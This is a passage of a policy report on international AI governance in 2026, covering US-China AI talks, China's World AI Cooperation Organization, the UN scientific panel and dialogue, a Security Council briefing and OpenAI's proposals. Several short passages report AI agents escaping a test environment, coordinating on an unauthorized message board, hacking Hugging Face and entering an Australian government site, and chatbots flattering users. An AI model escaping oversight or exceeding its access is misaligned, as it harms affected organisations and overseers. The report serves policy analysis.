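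The first version would cover a missile defense system that picks its own targets in seconds. The last would allow almost any autonomous weapon if a general had ordered the operation. The last is much easier for both militaries to accept because they are investing in drones. It is also probably closest to what the presidents meant. Any version covers more than the 2024 nuclear promise, but that promise concerned one clearly defined decision.

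Both governments had promised a session of the AI dialogue for November, but AsiaOne's report does not mention one, so it is unclear whether officials held one apart from the presidents' meeting. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, mainly to settle tariffs and the future of a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027. A new trade dispute could quickly end the AI dialogue.

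Offering China more chips may give Washington less influence in AI talks than it hopes, because China is already turning down chips it is allowed to buy. In May the US cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each. Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of them because it was trying to build its own, though he thought it was probably many years behind.

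### First step or substitute?

Bloomberg reported that the global body Lehane described in May would include China. No such body exists, but the United States and China have a direct channel for talks on AI, and analysts disagree about whether it helps.

Triolo is among those who see bilateral talks as a way to bring China in. He argues that the Mythos release makes guardrails, crisis channels and defensive cooperation necessary, and that it makes little sense to exclude such a large country from shared efforts to protect critical infrastructure. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, was "cautiously optimistic" before Xi's visit and called communication a "starting place" (Capelouto, 2026, *OpenAI exec is ‘cautiously optimistic’ about the US working with China*). In the DigiChina collection, Junmin Wang, a sociologist at the University of Memphis, makes a more modest case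 for the two trade and investment boards that the May summit created. Wang doubts that permanent institutions produce trust, but thinks they can make it harder for either side to wreck a truce on a whim. An AI dialogue could have the same effect.

Liu (2026), a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, gives the best reasons to expect the talks to substitute for a global body in *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing*. She describes the Beijing process as bilateral, transactional, and dependent on the two leaders. Allies may hear about decisions afterward instead of helping to make them. She also argues that Xi welcomes being treated as Washington's principal counterpart but doesn't necessarily want the duties of running the world jointly. If so, a private channel suits Beijing well because it provides that status without inspectors. Liu was writing about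 the relationship as a whole, months before the AI dialogue existed, and China is also promoting its own world AI organization. But her worry applies to the incident channel. If an American model damaged hospitals in India, the Indian government would have no right under this arrangement to the warning that Beijing received.

Nuclear arms control offers precedents for both global and two-country agreements. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to a disarmament conference in Geneva. Other countries then won changes, including the commitment to pursue disarmament. The superpowers' later treaties limiting their own missiles included only the two of them. This was mostly because they could count each other's missiles themselves, whereas stopping other countries from getting the bomb required those countries' signatures.

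By that logic, the incident channel and the promise about military AI will probably stay bilateral. To keep dangerous models from criminals, however, the US and China would need other governments to enforce whatever they agreed, because the criminals and the servers they rent may be in any country. Their planned exchange on testing could stay bilateral or extend to other countries. If they settled on a common test for dangerous hacking ability and published it, other countries' safety institutes could adopt it within months. But the current American test is classified, so the US would first have to agree to share a different one.

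## China's plan for a World AI Cooperation Organization

China has made more progress toward a global AI body than OpenAI has. By November 2026, 38 countries had signed an agreement to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai, and China had ratified it. But WAICO would do different work from the body Lehane described. Its founders talk mostly about helping developing countries obtain and use AI, and they have not announced that it would have any power to inspect data centers or hold back dangerous models.

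### From principles to a treaty

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, at a Beijing forum for countries in the Belt and Road program, through which China finances infrastructure abroad. The Biden administration had tightened its chip controls the day before. In this short statement of principles, China said every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its size or political system, and opposed exclusive groups and technological monopolies that hold others back. It also supported risk-based testing, human control over AI, and talks within the United Nations on an international body to govern the technology.

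Less than two years later, China proposed an organization outside the UN. Premier Li Qiang presented the plan on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference, an annual event in Shanghai. Li warned delegates, many of them from developing countries, about an AI "monopoly", according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. The plan offered them training, research partnerships and open-source models.

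The Chinese government published a 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan at the same conference, three days after the White House released its own AI plan. The Chinese plan covers infrastructure, data, energy use, technical standards, safety and training. On safety, it encourages governments to assess risks, develop tests and share information about threats, but sets no deadlines or penalties. China also used the plan to back the UN's scientific panel and dialogue on AI while preparing its own organization.

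Xi then promoted the idea at the 2025 APEC summit in South Korea. Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) dates the leaders' session to 1 November 2025. The US skipped the leaders' part of the summit, as Tanner and colleagues note, and its absence left Xi free to present China as the champion of multilateral cooperation.

Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, and Xi announced the organization the next day when he opened that year's conference. Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica, according to 央视新闻's *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026), a report from the state broadcaster CCTV. This brought the total to 37, and by November China's foreign ministry counted 38.

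It is less clear whether WAICO exists yet as a working organization. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), the state news agency's article on Xi's announcement, treats its creation as complete. But two days later another Xinhua article, 孙 and 周's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026), called the signing important progress at one stage of the process. In November the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun was still talking about preparations and getting the organization up and running, as 曹 and 孙 reported in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026). Guo said China had been the first to ratify. A signature usually shows that a government intends to join, and ratification binds it, so when China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November, probably only one of the 38 founding members had finished joining.

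China also hosted APEC in 2026. It scheduled a ministerial meeting on digital technology and AI for 23 July, a week after the signing. Xi promoted AI cooperation again before the leaders met in Shenzhen in November. APEC works by consensus and the US is a member, so Xi could promote WAICO there but had little chance of getting the group to adopt it.

### What the founders have not published

The legislature's decision, published in the newspaper 北京日报 (Beijing Daily) as *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026), is one sentence long. It approves the agreement that China's representative signed in July but does not include the agreement's text. The Chinese government does not appear to have published the text elsewhere. The best official description is the summary in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The table sets out what the government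 has announced and a list of functions from a regional communications body.

| Feature | Announced | Missing from the announcements |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Independent intergovernmental organization | The agreement's full text |
| Seat | Shanghai | The powers and size of the staff |
| Members | 29 countries at the signing, 38 by November | A full list; the rules for joining and leaving |
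| Decisions | "Extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits" | The voting rule; whether any country has a veto |
| Funding | Nothing | What each member pays, and how much comes from China |
| Tasks | Cooperation, governance and training; technical standards and open-source software | Whether any standard binds members; any role in testing or inspection |
| United Nations | Follows the purposes of the UN Charter | Any formal link or duty to report |
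| Start of work | China's ratification | How many other countries must ratify |

The most important missing detail is the voting rule. If each of the 38 members had one vote, China would have less than 3% of the votes. If votes depended on contributions, China could easily have a majority. The phrase about "extensive consultation" doesn't make the rule clear, because Chinese diplomats use it for many projects, including the Belt and Road. It might mean that members decide by consensus, in which case any member, including China, could block a decision.

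The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China founded in Beijing a decade earlier, is one precedent. China holds roughly 26% of the votes, and the biggest decisions need 75%, so it can block them alone. Britain and Germany joined anyway, over American objections. They could read the bank's articles of agreement before deciding, but a government considering WAICO would have to ask Beijing for the text.

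The reference to the UN Charter doesn't make WAICO a UN agency, since any organization can promise to follow the Charter's purposes. The Chinese announcements mention nothing like the IAEA's referrals to the Security Council. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative. His attendance and remark gave Beijing some of the UN's prestige without UN supervision.

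### Beijing's reasons

Chinese officials base their plan on equality between states. Under the 2023 initiative, this also means that nobody should use AI to interfere in another country's internal affairs or social order. An organization built on that principle would almost certainly leave decisions about censorship to each government. OpenAI's founders also left such questions to individual countries in 2023, so the two plans wouldn't necessarily conflict on this point.

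WAICO is most likely to attract members by offering access to AI. The UN's scientific panel found that the US has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%, which leaves about 10% for all other countries. Guo said WAICO would focus on practical cooperation and training for developing countries. At the July conference, an official also promised that China would provide high-performance open-source models to the world, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI integration, wider use will empower industries* (2026).

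*人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in the state-owned Economic Daily (经济日报), adds that developing countries have far too little say in AI governance and that existing efforts are fragmented. The first complaint is fair, but founding another organization would add to the fragmentation unless the others eventually move their work into it.

Beijing also objects to American export controls. China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*, a consultancy's summary of a Chinese commentary, describes a choice between a multilateral, open-source path led by China and an American path centered on export controls. China would benefit if the controls disappeared, but that doesn't make its objection wrong, and many developing countries also worry about losing access. WAICO can do little about the controls, because Nvidia would still need an American export license even if every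 member condemned them.

Safety is one of the organization's aims, but not a prominent one. Under the agreement, members are supposed to keep AI developing in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of mostly post-Soviet countries, lists the main functions as harmonizing technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software. None of these functions would help a government find out whether a new model could help someone build a biological weapon.

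The conference produced an action plan on AI ethics, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026). It also produced an action plan on cooperation and development, which Tanner and colleagues report covers eight areas, including computing, open ecosystems and security governance. The program therefore includes safety, but not the tests and limits that OpenAI has proposed for frontier models.

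This probably reflects demand as much as Chinese preferences. In consultations before the UN's July dialogue, governments were the only group to rank building up countries' own abilities first, while most other groups put safety first. A health minister whose clinics have no AI has little reason to spend political effort on superintelligence. But the promise of open models conflicts with Washington and Beijing's shared goal of keeping dangerous tools from criminals. If WAICO helped distribute a model with Mythos-level hacking ability, no later agreement could recall the copies.

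### What China might make of OpenAI's offer

Official Chinese accounts of the signing and ratification do not mention OpenAI, so Beijing's view of the company's idea has to be inferred from China's other positions. In September, the headline of Gizmodo's *OpenAI Calls for US to Lead Global AI Standards* (2026) included the question "Will China Be Okay With That?" OpenAI had just published its plan for American-led standards to cover frontier models and recursive self-improvement.

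China would very likely not accept American leadership of a global AI body. China says it welcomes more countries in WAICO, so the US could presumably apply. It would become the 39th founding or ordinary member of an organization in Shanghai, with unknown voting rights and under rules it had no part in writing. No American administration would accept that. Lehane's idea, as Bloomberg paraphrased it, would give China roughly the same position in an American-led body.

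China might join a US-led AI body on the terms it got at the IAEA, which were a seat on the Board and few duties, particularly if membership brought early warning of software flaws that American models had found. Being in WAICO wouldn't have to prevent this, since countries often belong to overlapping organizations. The obstacles would be the chip controls and CAISI's instructions to secure American dominance of the standards.

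By August OpenAI was describing cooperation among democracies instead, so Beijing had little reason to answer its earlier invitation. The company no longer seemed to be making that invitation, and the US government had never made it. Beijing could also discuss incidents with Washington directly, recruit developing countries to WAICO, and keep supporting the UN.

### Who signed

The original members included ten African and twelve Asian countries. The others were Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*, which relied on Reuters. No EU country was among the first 37 signatories.

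Some of these governments would sign almost any agreement Washington disliked, but not all of them would. Digital Policy Alert's *Agreement on Establishment of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization was signed* lists Indonesia, Brazil and South Africa, large democracies with their own reasons for wanting more influence over AI. Brazil had been one of France's partner countries at the G7 summit a month earlier. The three countries' membership makes it hard to dismiss WAICO as a group of autocracies, though the later arrival of Iran and Sudan will put off some Western governments that might have considered becoming observers.

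China's neighbors have been the most enthusiastic. The president of Kazakhstan, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, told the conference that WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping the future of AI. The Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a security and economic group that China helped found, has adopted a declaration on deepening AI cooperation. Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* reproduces the declaration with the names of nine governments, all of which have also signed the WAICO agreement. India is a member of the group but is not among the nine. It held its own AI summit in February, and OpenAI listed it as a potential partner in September, so it may see no need to join WAICO.

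The United States has responded indirectly. At the UN dialogue in Geneva the week before the signing, American officials argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while the Chinese presented their cheap open models as a public good. Few large American technology companies appeared at the Shanghai conference. An Asian diplomat told Reuters that China "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries", but added that it had been making inroads in Southeast Asia by helping countries build their skills.

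### A sales network for Chinese AI?

Critics see WAICO as a way for China to gain influence and sell technology. Outlook Business called it a bid to challenge American influence over the rules. China could gain these advantages through routine technical choices. For example, WAICO might recommend a format for connecting AI systems to hospital records that Chinese products already use. If hospitals in member countries then asked for that format in their contracts, American and European suppliers would have to rebuild their products or lose the sale. After a few years, the hospitals would have trained their staff on Chinese systems, and switching would be expensive even if nobody had required them to buy Chinese products.

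There is some evidence for this reading. Officials promised more than 300 product debuts at the conference where Xi announced the organization, and China's economic planning agency released a collection of successful AI applications covering more than 20 countries, which could also serve as marketing. Xinhua mentioned in its article on the founding that China's core AI industries were worth over 1.2 trillion yuan, about $175 billion, in 2025. None of this shows that WAICO will favor Chinese companies, and its unpublished rules might even prevent it. China could publish those rules if it wanted to reassure people about this.

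The United States does the same thing through its AI Exports Program, and is more open about it. The State Department also runs Pax Silica, a group it launched in December 2025 to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. Ten partners joined at a summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June, bringing the number of signatories to 24. The US and 34 other countries also signed a statement there in favor of AI growth. The Pax Silica declaration isn't binding, but the department has offered three grants of $1 million to $50 million each for a system to speed up shipments of chips and minerals. The system will start with a trial at Panama's ports.

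This reply is right about American motives, but it doesn't show that WAICO is harmless. A country choosing between the two sides would do better to ask how easily it could leave either one. China's offer looks safer on models. A government that has downloaded an open model can keep running it, whereas Anthropic's foreign customers lost access overnight in June because of one letter. That advantage shrinks if the country also relies on Chinese data centers and engineers, or if Chinese labs stop releasing their best models. The US also still offers better chips and models. Neither side is very open, since Washington has also kept its framework for testing frontier models secret.

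### Kazakhstan's position

Kazakhstan, a middle-income country, has joined both camps. It entered Pax Silica at the June summit and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. If it bought 1,000 H100 chips to build and run a Kazakh-language AI assistant for doctors, the chips would cost $30 million at $30,000 each and draw about 1 megawatt.

Through WAICO, Kazakhstan could get an open Chinese model, training for its engineers and some influence over technical standards, though how much is unknown. It would have to pay any dues and meet any obligations in the agreement. It would also become responsible for the model's safety filters, which it might not realize at first. A downloaded model such as GLM-5.2 runs without any filters its developer may use on its own service, so the health ministry would have to add filters and test whether they worked in Kazakh. WAICO has not announced any program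 to help with this.

An American-led body like the one OpenAI has suggested would be more useful for testing. Kazakhstan might learn methods from other institutes, receive warnings about dangerous models and, if Washington adopted Altman's idea from July, get access to the best American models. In return, it would have to set up an institute, or at least a competent office, and follow common rules.

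Limits on training would hardly affect Kazakhstan's project unless they were very strict. Running at 40% of their top speed, the 1,000 chips would need almost eight years to perform 10²⁶ operations, and adapting someone else's model takes far fewer operations than that. But the chips would pass 10²⁴ operations, the limit in the strictest treaty proposal, in 29 days, and Kazakhstan would then need permission or have to stop. A rule that also counted the computing used to train the original Chinese model could apply to the project before it began.

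| | China's organization | An American-led body | Current American programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan would gain | Open models, training, a share in setting standards | Test methods, warnings, possibly access to frontier models | Supply-chain cooperation; possible financing for American technology |
| Kazakhstan would owe | Unpublished dues and duties; its own safety work | A testing office; compliance with common rules | Compliance with export controls; payment for what it buys |
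| Main risk | Dependence on Chinese suppliers and a host with unknown voting power | Rules written mainly by countries with frontier labs | Loss of access if Washington changes its mind |

Because of the chips, Kazakhstan would be subject to American rules whichever body it preferred. If it had a much larger data center and rented a significant share of it to a Chinese lab, the American rule of 19 November would require a license for the advanced chips inside. Joining WAICO would not exempt it, even though the purpose of joining is to cooperate with China.

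Kazakhstan can probably stay in both camps as long as neither side makes it choose. Incompatible standards would be the first problem. If the Shanghai organization recommended one test for medical AI and a US-led body required another, the ministry would have to pay for both, or pick one and lose some of its suppliers.

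## The United Nations dialogue and scientific panel

All members of the United Nations, including the United States and China, already belong to one international process on AI governance. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments, companies and outside experts. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of 40 specialists who assess evidence to inform the Dialogue. Neither can inspect a data center, set a binding rule or hold back a model's release. In September 2026, about 20 countries called for exploring a stronger institution, and Altman made OpenAI's case to the Security Council.

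### How the two bodies came about

A UN advisory group recommended a scientific panel in September 2024, according to CSIS, and governments committed to a panel and a dialogue that month in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on technology. Their main argument was that most countries had been left out of AI governance. UN DESA's *UN Opens Historic Debate on Global AI Governance* cites a 2024 UN count in which 118 countries belonged to none of the major AI governance initiatives and seven, all developed, belonged to every one.

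The General Assembly created both bodies on 26 August 2025 by adopting resolution 79/325 without a vote. The dialogue is meant for discussing cooperation and sharing lessons, according to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. The panel must keep its reports "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it can conclude that a method of controlling AI agents doesn't work but can't tell governments to ban the agents. Neither body covers military AI, the subject on which Trump and Xi came closest to a specific promise.

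The UN chose the panel's 40 members from candidates in 140 countries. They serve as individuals and come from all five UN regions. No country may have more than two members, and the United States and China each have two. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize.

The General Assembly approved the scientific panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. China voted in favor, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. No country has a veto in the Assembly, so the panel went ahead despite US opposition, with American scientists among its members.

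Washington has more influence over the funding. The resolution asked UN staff to support the panel and the dialogue largely from existing resources, and the US is assessed for 22% of the UN's regular budget, more than any other country. In *AI Governance Discussions in the UNGA*, BISI expected tension between supporters and sceptics of centralized governance to grow once the new bodies began receiving funding.

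### The panel's first report

The panel released a preliminary report at the start of July 2026. According to a summary by Tanner and colleagues, it found that the size of the software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control the agents lagged behind. If that pace continued, agents could handle tasks roughly three to six times as large by the dialogue's next session, ten months later. The panel also said that, as a result, governments may get the evidence they need to regulate well too late to use it.

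The panel also examined harm that had already happened or was easier to measure, and documented links between severe mental health problems and chatbots' tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It argued that poorer countries need more than access to AI products, because the gap between countries comes from differences in their power to influence how AI develops, which includes having skilled people, infrastructure and capable public agencies.

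The co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought recommendations would politicize the evidence. That was sensible for a panel whose members come from rival countries, but Bengio made that position harder to maintain in September by asking the Security Council for licensing of frontier AI. Licensing may well be a good idea, but a government that opposes it now has a reason to question the neutrality of the panel's next report. In July, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and colleagues had already argued in Tech Policy Press that the preliminary report did not establish the panel's independence.

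The panel can work faster than its yearly schedule suggests. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment, coordinated through an unauthorized message board and hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The panel had published a brief on the incident by the time the General Assembly opened in September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Two months is quick for the UN, and the brief gives governments that distrust OpenAI's account a second source.

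### Two days in Geneva

The first dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, after six months of consultations that drew more than 1,500 written submissions. The UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired it. The program covered AI's opportunities, the gap between rich and poor countries, safety, and human rights and oversight. Guterres called for a global governance system and asked that every AI data center run on renewable energy by 2030.

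The United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, rather than a minister. She talked about economic growth and liberty and, according to notes by the G20 Interfaith Forum (2026), described a new industry that would bring large benefits if people adopted AI widely. The Chinese delegation promoted its open models. The European Commission's Roberto Viola kept closer to the panel's purpose than either of them, asking for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warning against a race to the bottom.

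The co-chairs wrote a summary of the session, and governments did not vote on its conclusions. At a private meeting of AI policy experts later that month, several participants were fairly positive and thought the dialogue had given developing countries their first real chance to influence global AI governance. Others found the dialogue abstract and couldn't see what would come next.

Some of the more practical work happened nearby, at a summit run by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications technology. The ITU adopted a standard for benchmarking large AI models in March 2025 and is turning it into a testing system. Tech Policy Press' *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI* quotes Bilel Jamoussi, deputy director of the ITU's standards bureau, who considers standards the most practical place to start because consensus on AI governance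 has "proven elusive". The US and China are both ITU members, so their engineers could agree there on how to test a model even if their governments don't agree on how to respond to the results.

### The call for control of frontier AI

On 21 September, Finland and Norway launched an appeal that went much further than the dialogue had. The text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), cites AI systems that had recently gotten around test safeguards and broken into real systems. It makes three requests:

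- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing", and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organizations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and help every region obtain expertise and trusted testing.
- UN members should explore creating an institution that could write standards, make verification possible and bring governments together "when capability thresholds are crossed".

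The institution in the last request resembles the one OpenAI's founders proposed in 2023, but it would not have the power to restrict a model's release, and the signatories only want to "explore" it. They oddly address their request for mandatory testing to companies, since a test that a company imposes on itself is voluntary. The signatories would have to pass laws to make testing mandatory.

Counts of the supporters differ. The original list has 22 names. Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission, and the other 21 are leaders and ministers from 20 countries, including Finland's president and prime minister. The Finnish president's office described it as a list of 22 leaders from 20 countries. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and noted that the US, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed.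 By 25 September there were 26 countries, still without the US or China, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026).

The signatories include both Western and non-Western countries. Kazakhstan and South Africa signed both this appeal and the agreement to found China's organization in Shanghai, and Kenya, Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates signed the appeal too. The original list also included leaders from Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the EU, which make up half the members of the network of AI safety institutes. A body built from that network, as Lehane suggested in May, would therefore start with several governments that want it to do more than compare test methods.

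In Paris on 9 November, governments, researchers and large AI companies made a further pledge to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents, as Teige (2026) reports in *Finland's AI Safety Push*. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) refers to a "common responsibility" to build advanced AI that is safe and widely available. The companies' involvement is useful because they hold the models that the September signatories want to test.

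### Altman at the Security Council

The Security Council's meeting on 23 September 2026 was its first specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI systems, though it had debated AI several times before. France convened the meeting, and the French foreign minister chaired it. Bengio and Altman spoke in person, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face joined by video.

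The Council met at an awkward time for OpenAI, whose agents had hacked Delangue's company, Hugging Face, in July. As the Council met, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told reporters that an OpenAI agent had also gotten into an Australian government website in June, according to *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026), a Reuters story published by Chronicle.lu. Delangue told the Council that Hugging Face had used a Chinese model to defend itself because comparable American tools had more restrictions. His example was a better argument for including China than most of the diplomats' speeches, though it also shows why people worry about models with few restrictions.

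Bengio named catastrophic misuse, concentrated power and loss of control over AI as the three main threats. He asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026) reports the request for licensing.

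Altman said he largely agreed with Bengio. He argued that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, whether people estimated it at 10% or 0.1%, and that companies should not train a model without a strong case that it would stay under human control. He made several requests of governments, which Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*:

- They should agree on common standards for testing capabilities, assessing risks and keeping human oversight, so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance.
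- They should set up rapid reporting of AI incidents.
- They should open secure channels between governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts for warnings about new threats.
- They should write standards that don't protect established companies and that work for both open and closed models.

Altman asked for less than he had in his 2023 Senate testimony, when he called for licenses. At the Council, Bengio made that request. Altman's 0.1% remark, however, implies a far stricter rule than any of his requests. Nobody knows how to show that a model's chance of causing a catastrophe is below one in a thousand, so a company that took the remark literally might have to stop training new models. Altman said that OpenAI had slowed down on its own before and would do so again. But ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI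 and Anthropic had both released new models in the week since they first called for slower progress.

He also told the Council that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". Two days earlier, OpenAI had called for a US-led coalition on standards (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*). The two positions are compatible if the US only starts the process, but most of the countries in the chamber would want to know what the process would lead to.

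Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Governments could probably agree on that quickly, partly because the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention already bans developing such weapons by any means. Amodei also suggested systems for evaluating frontier models and verifying commitments, which would add much more but be much harder to agree on.

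### How the Council's members responded

France wanted countries to write common rules within the UN and set up a global mechanism. Britain's foreign secretary asked for more transparency from companies and better preparation for accidents. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, the Chinese ambassador, Fu Cong, called for cooperation that gave equal weight to development and security. Kratsios, speaking for the US, said that rapid progress was no reason to pause and that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Russia wanted each country to decide its own controls and any talks to proceed by consensus among governments.

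Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, took seriously the calls to slow frontier AI but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping" (quoted in Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*). A limit on new training would let today's leaders keep their models while denying everyone else the right to catch up, a problem the Baruch Plan also had. To address Dar's concern, a pacing agreement would need to guarantee some access to existing models.

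The meeting was a briefing, so it produced no decision. A binding measure on frontier AI had no realistic chance anyway, because the US and Russia, which both have vetoes, rejected central control that day for different reasons.

### Universal membership or the ability to act

| Forum | Who takes part | The US and China | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | 40 experts | Two members each | Publish assessments |
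| Global Dialogue | All 193 UN members, companies and other groups | Both took part | Discuss, with a summary by the co-chairs |
| Security Council | 15 countries | Both have a veto | Bind all UN members |
| Call for Control | 20 countries and the European Commission at launch | Neither signed | Ask; each government can legislate at home |

Supporters of universal membership make both a moral and a practical case. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, made the moral case in September when she asked for "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". The practical case is that AI incidents don't stay in the countries that build the models. OpenAI's agent got into an Australian website, and the next one could get into a hospital's records in Bangladesh. The affected country needs a way to receive a warning, and the company needs to know whom to call. Action against criminals also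 depends on every country's help, and a government has little reason to enforce rules it had no part in writing. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) goes further and argues that the UN must lead.

The main argument against the UN process is that it is too slow. The Stimson Center complains that many UN procedures date from "an era of telegrams". The dialogue meets for two days a year, and at the panel's estimated pace, AI agents' abilities would double about two to three times between meetings. UN members also disagree with one another about much more than the US and China do. In September, Türkiye's president asked for a UN convention on AI, Argentina's president rejected preemptive regulation, and Nigeria's vice president refused to "surrender our technological future to paranoia". India insisted on each nation's right to shape its own AI.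 Any text that all four countries could accept would probably have little substance.

A smaller group could act sooner. The signatories of the September appeal could refuse to let companies sell a frontier model in their countries until independent evaluators had tested it, and few companies would want to lose the German, Canadian and Australian markets at once. But a company could delay its release there and sell elsewhere, as American companies have sometimes done in Europe. The rule also wouldn't cover a model that a lab in California or Beijing used only internally, and much of the risk from self-improving AI would arise from such internal use.

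Disagreement between the US and China is probably a bigger obstacle than the UN's size. The two countries also disagreed in the Security Council, which has only 15 members. Strict limits on frontier training need both countries' consent in any forum. Shared facts, a common definition of an incident and a list of people to call need much less agreement, and they are more useful when more countries take part. The UN is well suited to that work, and the panel has already started some of it.

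The panel has a three-year mandate, but the dialogue is authorized for only one more session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, when governments will also review the Global Digital Compact. Guterres, the dialogue's most prominent supporter, leaves office at the end of December. The General Assembly could extend the dialogue over American objections, as it did in appointing the panel, but it can't make the United States attend.

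## OpenAI's proposals after the briefing, June to December 2026

Altman's requests to the Security Council were part of a longer series of proposals. Between 2 June and 30 November, OpenAI published about ten documents that touched on international control of AI. It asked for much stricter rules inside the United States than it had in 2025, but for fairly weak rules between countries. The proposals mostly left out China, whose inclusion had made Lehane's remarks newsworthy.

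### Compulsory tests that can't stop a release

The series began with OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law that came out on the day Trump signed his order on voluntary review. OpenAI wanted Congress to go further and require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release, once CAISI had enough staff and equipment. CAISI would test a model's abilities and safeguards and recommend fixes, but its job would be "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed its legal deadline because it lacked people or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

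*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), an Institute for Security and Technology commentary with the same title as the blueprint, argues that the evaluation requirement "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". For example, if CAISI had three teams and each evaluation took six weeks, it could finish 26 evaluations a year. If companies submitted 40 models and major updates, they could legally release the other 14 untested. CAISI's capacity was small in 2026, when it had about $10 million a year and no permanent director.

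The commentary also objects that OpenAI left important terms undefined, such as "critical safety incident". In 2022, Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, but four years later officials still had not settled which incidents companies must report. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that several of the blueprint's main requirements also depend on test methods and certified assessors that do not exist yet.

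OpenAI anticipated some of this criticism. It wanted Congress to build up CAISI first and add duties gradually, and it warned against relying on "a single institutional gatekeeper" when outside testers could also examine models. That is a good argument for having several testers, but not for denying all of them the power to stop a release. A better argument for denying them that power is that companies will be more open with an examiner who can't punish them. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* was more favorable, saying the document "exceeds expectations a lot", although the implementation details would matter.

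The blueprint would also have organizations certified by CAISI periodically examine the largest developers' security, internal use of advanced models and progress toward recursive self-improvement (RSI). This would give the government some view of self-improving AI while a company was still building it, before any test of the finished model.

OpenAI's international proposals took up much less of the document. It wanted "democratic nations" to develop compatible rules, channels for sharing information and joint responses to serious incidents. The network of AI safety institutes would help them measure RSI and could become "a foundation for coordinated action" if governments later needed stronger safeguards. Over time, the network could also help governments judge whether others were carrying out agreed safeguards. This is close to verification, and it is the nearest OpenAI came in these months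 to explaining how linked institutes might grow into something like the IAEA. But OpenAI did not mention inspectors or a treaty, and the passage concerns democracies.

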